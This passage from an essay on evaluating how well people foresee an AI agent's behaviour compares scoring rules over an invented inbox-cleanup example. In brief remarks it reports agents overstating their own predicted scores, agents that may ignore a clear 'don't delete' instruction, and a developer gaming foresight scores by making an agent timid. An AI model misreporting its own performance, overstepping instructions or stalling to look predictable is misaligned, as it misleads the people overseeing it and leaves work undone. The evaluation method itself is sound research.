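| Archives | 60% | 70% | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Deletes | 25% | 4% | 4.64 | 1.47 |
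| Unsubscribes | 10% | 1% | 6.64 | 1.53 |
| Asks | 5% | 25% | 2.00 | 1.05 |

Weighting each score by how often the action happens gives an expected logarithmic score of 2.23 bits, where lower is better. Assigning 25% to each of the four actions would have scored 2.00 bits, so the principal did worse than a uniform guess.

Not all of the 2.23 bits are the principal's fault, because the agent varies between runs. Let qᵢ be the share of runs in which the agent takes action i. Then

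−Σ qᵢ log₂ pᵢ = −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ + Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / pᵢ)

The first term on the right depends only on the agent. It is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes. Here it is 1.49 bits, which is what someone who knew the exact percentages would score. The remaining 0.74 bits come from the principal's misjudgment. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, explains that an advantage of one bit means giving twice as much probability, on average, to what happens, so an advantage of 0.74 bits means giving about 1.7 times as much. Relative prediction accuracy can't separate the agent's unpredictability from the principal's misjudgment, because it compares only averages.

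*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that every strictly proper score splits in this way. The principal's expected Brier score is 0.67, of which about 0.57 comes from the agent's variation and 0.10 from misjudgment. Even a perfect forecast would therefore have an expected score of about 0.57. According to *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025), a score of exactly 0 may point to a serious error. In a forecasting study, for instance, a participant might have seen the results.

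Coarser categories can make the same forecast look much better. Suppose the researchers had combined archiving and deleting into "removes the newsletters from the inbox". The agent does this in 85% of runs, and the principal gave it a 74% chance. The misjudgment falls from 0.74 bits to 0.39, and the principal's score of 1.13 bits is now better than the 1.58 bits for giving every category equal probability. Yet the principal knows no more than before about whether the mail will still exist. The categories should separate any two actions whose difference matters to the principal.

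### When the two scores disagree

Giving every outcome the same probability has an expected Brier score of 0.75. The principal's 0.67 is lower, and therefore better by this measure. Both scoring rules would rank a perfect forecast first, but Du points out that strictly proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasts in different orders.

In the inbox example, the disagreement comes from how the scores treat small probabilities. The Brier score rewards the principal for knowing that archiving is the most common action, and it limits the penalty for underestimating deletion. If the principal had forecast 0.4% for deletion instead of 4%, and moved the difference to archiving, the Brier score would have risen only from 0.67 to 0.69, while the logarithmic score would have risen from 2.23 bits to 3.02.

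*The problem with the Brier score* (Jewson, 2004) gives a starker case. For an event that happens one time in ten, the Brier score on average gives a better score to a forecast of 0% than to one of 25%. Jewson calls the 0% forecast "a disaster", since it rules out something that happens fairly often, and recommends a score based on the logarithm instead. That score ranks the 25% forecast higher only if the event happens at least once, not in every sample as Jewson claims. In ten trials there is a 35% chance that the event never happens, and then the 0% forecast gets the better result under either score.

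The Brier score isn't simply wrong here, because 0% is closer to 10% than 25% is. Which error matters more depends on what people will do with the forecast. Suppose that backing up an inbox costs 50 cents and losing it costs $50. A backup is worthwhile if the chance of loss is above 1%, so its owner needs to know which side of 1% the true chance is on. Gneiting and Raftery show that the Brier score gives equal weight to every such threshold, whereas the logarithmic score gives a threshold t a weight of

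1 / [t(1 − t)]

The logarithmic score gives a threshold of 1% about 25 times as much weight as one of 50%. This makes it better suited to actions that are rare and harmful, such as deleting an inbox or emailing a stranger.

Du also objects that the Brier score depends partly on how a forecaster divided probability among the actions that didn't happen. Suppose the agent deletes the newsletters. One person gave deletion 30% and archiving 70%, and another gave deletion 20% and split the rest evenly among the other three actions. The second person gets the better Brier score, 0.85 against 0.98, even though they thought deletion was less likely.

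With the logarithmic score, a single forecast of 0% for something that then happens can ruin a person's average. Researchers can limit the damage by allowing no forecast below, say, 0.1%, which caps the penalty at about 10 bits, but they are then choosing how heavily to penalize calling something impossible. Neither score reflects how much harm an action does, so it makes sense to report results for harmful actions separately.

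Some forecasts are of amounts, such as the cost of a run. Gneiting and Raftery recommend the continuous ranked probability score for these, which compares the whole forecast with the result and can be given in dollars. If the forecast is a single number, the score is the size of the error. Du objects that a forecast can score well even when the result is one the forecaster had ruled out. For example, someone who says a run will cost either $1 or $9, with equal probability, gets the same score if it costs $5 as if it costs $1.

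### Who else should forecast

A principal's score means little without other forecasters to compare it with. Guessing evenly, which gives every listed action the same probability, is a weak comparison because its score depends on the length of the list. In the inbox example, adding four actions that never happen would worsen that score from 2 bits to 3, and almost anyone could then beat it. The following table adds three comparisons that are more informative, using invented forecasts.

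| Forecaster | Archives / deletes / unsubscribes / asks (%) | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who knows the exact rates | 60 / 25 / 10 / 5 | 1.49 | 0.57 |
| An AI predictor | 65 / 15 / 10 / 10 | 1.56 | 0.58 |
| Someone who has seen ten past runs | 57 / 14 / 21 / 7 | 1.60 | 0.59 |
| A stranger who reads the instruction | 50 / 15 / 5 / 30 | 1.80 | 0.65 |
| Even guessing | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 2.00 | 0.75 |
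| The principal | 70 / 4 / 1 / 25 | 2.23 | 0.67 |

The person who saw ten runs watched the agent archive seven times, delete once and unsubscribe twice. The agent never asked, so a forecast based on these frequencies alone would have put the chance of asking at 0% and received an infinite penalty when the agent eventually did ask. To avoid this, they added one to each count, including the zero for asking, before calculating the percentages. *Predicting Failures of Point Forecasts* (2011) finds that yes-or-no forecasts need some adjustment of this kind, although the adjustment introduces a little bias.

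The benefit of seeing an agent's past runs depends on how many the forecaster sees. In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) trained a program to predict whether an unfamiliar bargaining agent would accept an offer. They scored the program on how well it ranked accepted offers above refused ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best version scored 0.67 with no past games from that agent and 0.83 with sixteen. Researchers should therefore report how many past runs their comparison forecasters saw.

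Even one run can contain more information than readers notice. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) ran a small reasoning model ten times on each question to measure how often it repeated its answers. They then trained a copy of the model to predict that frequency from a single run. The trained copy was more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same run as ordinary text. A person who has studied past runs may therefore still miss much of what a forecaster could learn from them.

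AI predictors can also do well without seeing any past runs. Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, had Claude estimate how accurately various AI systems would answer the questions in a test. Claude saw each system's name, a few public facts and some sample questions. Its estimates were about as accurate as those based on four to eight marked answers. All the systems and tests predated the end of Claude's training data, so it may do worse with new ones.

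An AI predictor may share the agent's faults. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, models read the logs of their own runs and forecast their scores on hidden tests. Every model's forecasts were too high on average, by 13 to 40 points. In *rTaste* (2026), where AI agents designed experiments and forecast whether certain results would occur, two Claude models instead gave probabilities that were too low.

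The agent's own model is therefore not an obvious choice of predictor. *rTaste* compared the agent that had designed the experiments with another model that saw only the agent's starting research paper and registered plans. The agent had no clear advantage, as the difference in Brier score was 0.006 and could be due to chance. Blandfort and Pawar found that each model's statements about itself described other models almost as well as they described that model.

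Averaging several forecasts improves accuracy. The average of six AI judges in *rTaste* had a Brier score of 0.179, better than the agents' own score of 0.192. Researchers should compare a single principal with individual strangers, because a group's average will probably score better even if its members know no more than the principal does.

### Finding the source of the error

These comparisons help separate the four sources of a wrong forecast. In the inbox example, chance accounts for 1.49 bits, because even someone who knew the exact rates would score that much. The rest could come from the wording, the principal's mental model or a departure from the instruction.

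The stranger forecast better than the principal, although both had read the same words, which suggests that the instruction was underspecified. A likely explanation is that the principal would never delete old mail and forecast as though the instruction ruled it out. The stranger saw only "clean up my inbox" and gave deletion a 15% chance.

If the principal and the strangers had made the same wrong forecast, but someone who had seen past runs had been right, the error would more likely have come from a mistaken mental model of the agent. If an AI predictor that had read only the instruction had forecast well, that would suggest that general knowledge about agents was enough to avoid the mistake.

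To test whether an agent disobeys clear instructions, researchers can add "Don't delete anything" to the instruction and run the agent again. If the deletions stop, the original wording had left the choice open. If they continue, the agent is disobeying, and a principal who still forecasts a 4% chance of deletion is overestimating its obedience.

A stranger might also beat the principal just by being better at estimating probabilities. To check this, each participant can forecast twice, once for their own instruction and once for somebody else's. Researchers can then compare each person's two scores to see whether having written the instruction helps or hurts.

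### Few runs and rare events

With only a few runs, luck can easily decide the result. In the inbox example, the principal's logarithmic score varies so much between runs that an average over 20 runs has a standard error of about 0.5 bits, twice the gap between the principal's score and that of even guessing. Researchers would need roughly 380 runs to show reliably that this one forecast was worse than even guessing. A study of 100 principals could use far fewer runs per principal, because much of the luck would cancel out across them.

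Having few runs also makes principals look worse at forecasting than they are. After a single run, the agent appears to do the same thing every time, so the entire score counts as the principal's misjudgment. With 20 runs and four possible actions, the estimate of the agent's variation is still about 0.1 bits too low on average, and the estimate of misjudgment is too high by the same amount. For the Brier score, researchers can correct this bias exactly by multiplying the estimated variation by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of runs.

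Forecasts of rare actions are even harder to score. If an agent emails a stranger in 0.5% of runs, there is a 90% chance that 20 runs will include no such email. A principal who said 0% will then get a better score than one who correctly said 0.5%. Combining 50 tasks with 20 runs each gives 1,000 runs and about five such emails. Researchers can also create situations that make the action more likely, as Gray Swan did with the shared cache, but they then measure foresight only for those situations.

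An average score can also hide rare harms. For this reason, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score. Otherwise, an agent that behaves well 99% of the time but causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% could score well.

### Principals who learn during the study

A principal who sees how the agent handled one inbox will forecast the next one differently. Forecasts made late in a study therefore reflect both what people learned during it and what they could foresee from an instruction. To measure foresight alone, researchers can collect all the forecasts before showing any results. If they want to study learning, they can show results to a random half of the participants and compare the two groups' forecasts on new tasks.

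People can also learn from the questions. Someone who has just been asked whether an agent will set up a filter may start mentioning filters in their instructions. Having principals write all their instructions before they see any of the questions prevents this, but it also keeps them from adjusting their instructions as they would in everyday use.

### Agents that are predictable because they do little

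An agent that stops to ask a question in every run is easy to predict. A principal who gives this a 90% chance scores 0.15 bits, far better than the 2.23 bits in the inbox example, but the inbox does not get any cleaner. A developer could therefore get good foresight scores by making the agent more timid.

Some measures of reliability have the same weakness. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and give the agent an outcome consistency of

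(2s − 1)²

where s is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, but so does one that always fails. (Pass^k avoids this, since it counts only success.) Their measure of predictability is also different from foresight, because it compares an agent's own stated confidence with its results.

Subtracting the agent's variation from the principal's score doesn't solve the problem, because a principal can easily learn that an agent always asks, and will then have almost no misjudgment left. Gneiting and Raftery describe a similar difficulty in weather forecasting, where some places and seasons are easier to predict than others. Forecasters there often use a skill score, which compares a forecast with a reference forecast for the same situations. With scores for which lower is better and 0 is ideal, it is

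skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / reference score)

If the reference is the stranger's forecast, the principal's skill is 1 − 2.23/1.80, or −0.24. Skill scores make comparisons between agents fairer, but they can reward dishonest forecasting when there are only a few forecasts, so researchers should pay people by the original score. Skill scores also don't measure whether an agent is useful, so a study that compares two agents should report, beside each foresight score, how often the agent finished the job without doing anything its principal had forbidden.
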